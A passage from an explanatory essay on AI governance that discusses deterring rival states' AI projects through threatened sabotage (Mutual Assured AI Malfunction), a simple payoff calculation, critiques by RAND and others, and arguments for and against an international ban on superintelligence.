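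### Threatening sabotage

A state that can't get its rival to agree to a ban might use force to stop the rival's AI development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) argue that the threat of sabotage already deters the major powers from trying to dominate one another through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state did try, for instance by having AI do all its AI research, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres.

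Conitzer's game shows why such a threat might work. At *r* = 3/4, a state gains 1/4 by starting alone. Suppose its rival would destroy the project with probability *s* before the project did any good or harm, and that the state's payoff would then be −1. The expected payoff from starting is 0.25 × (1 − *s*) − *s*, which is negative when *s* is above 0.2. A state that thinks *r* is only 1/4 expects to gain 3/4, so *s* would have to be above about 0.43 to deter it.

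Critics of the proposal include researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The rival has to notice in time, which is a serious difficulty. Research done by AI may look much like any other heavy use of a data centre, and a company's share of automated work can rise gradually without crossing an obvious threshold. The proposal requires a state to strike first on uncertain evidence, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see.

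Sabotage might also achieve little. A developer with copies of its weights and code could resume work in another data centre within weeks. Bombing would do more damage but could start a war, and a state's threat to bomb isn't credible if that state expects the war to do it more harm than the bombing would prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making escalation more predictable and building data centres far from cities. These steps would reduce the danger of war but not the uncertainty about what a rival's AI is doing. The draft treaty also allows states to disrupt a forbidden project, but only after inspections and sanctions have failed, which seems safer.

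### The case against a ban

Some opponents of a ban expect AI to bring benefits too large to postpone. About 60 million people die each year. If a ban delayed by ten years an AI that would prevent half of these deaths, the delay would lead to 300 million deaths. A 10 percent chance of human extinction, the figure that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, amounts to an expected loss of about 800 million people alive today. A ban that removed this risk would be worthwhile, but one that only lowered it from 10 to 7 percent would save an expected 240 million people, fewer than the 300 million who would die because of the delay.

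These numbers depend on extraordinary medical success, and they leave out future generations. Counting those generations equally would strongly favour the ban. The numbers also mean that supporters have to show both that the danger is real and that a ban would work, because a ban that some developers evade could delay the benefits and still leave most of the risk.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that a ban would push AI research underground, where independent programmers and private laboratories would experiment unmonitored. This is a strong objection to banning small experiments, which Scher admits inspectors can't find. It is weaker against banning frontier models, because a secret laboratory would have trouble getting enough chips to train one, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

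Other critics doubt the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. They would rather help society withstand accidents and misuse than keep powerful AI in a few hands. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against.

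A ban could also concentrate power. Governments would track chips, inspect research and monitor scientists, and Scher warns that bad actors could use these measures for political repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They suggest limiting the inspectors' authority and putting several countries in charge of it.

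Their comparison is fair if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence soon and could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, people would live under the surveillance all that time without having escaped anything. The draft treaty also gives the most authority to the United States and China, the two governments with the most to gain from keeping advanced AI away from everyone else. Both governments would have a say in when the ban ends, and might find reasons to keep it after the danger had passed.
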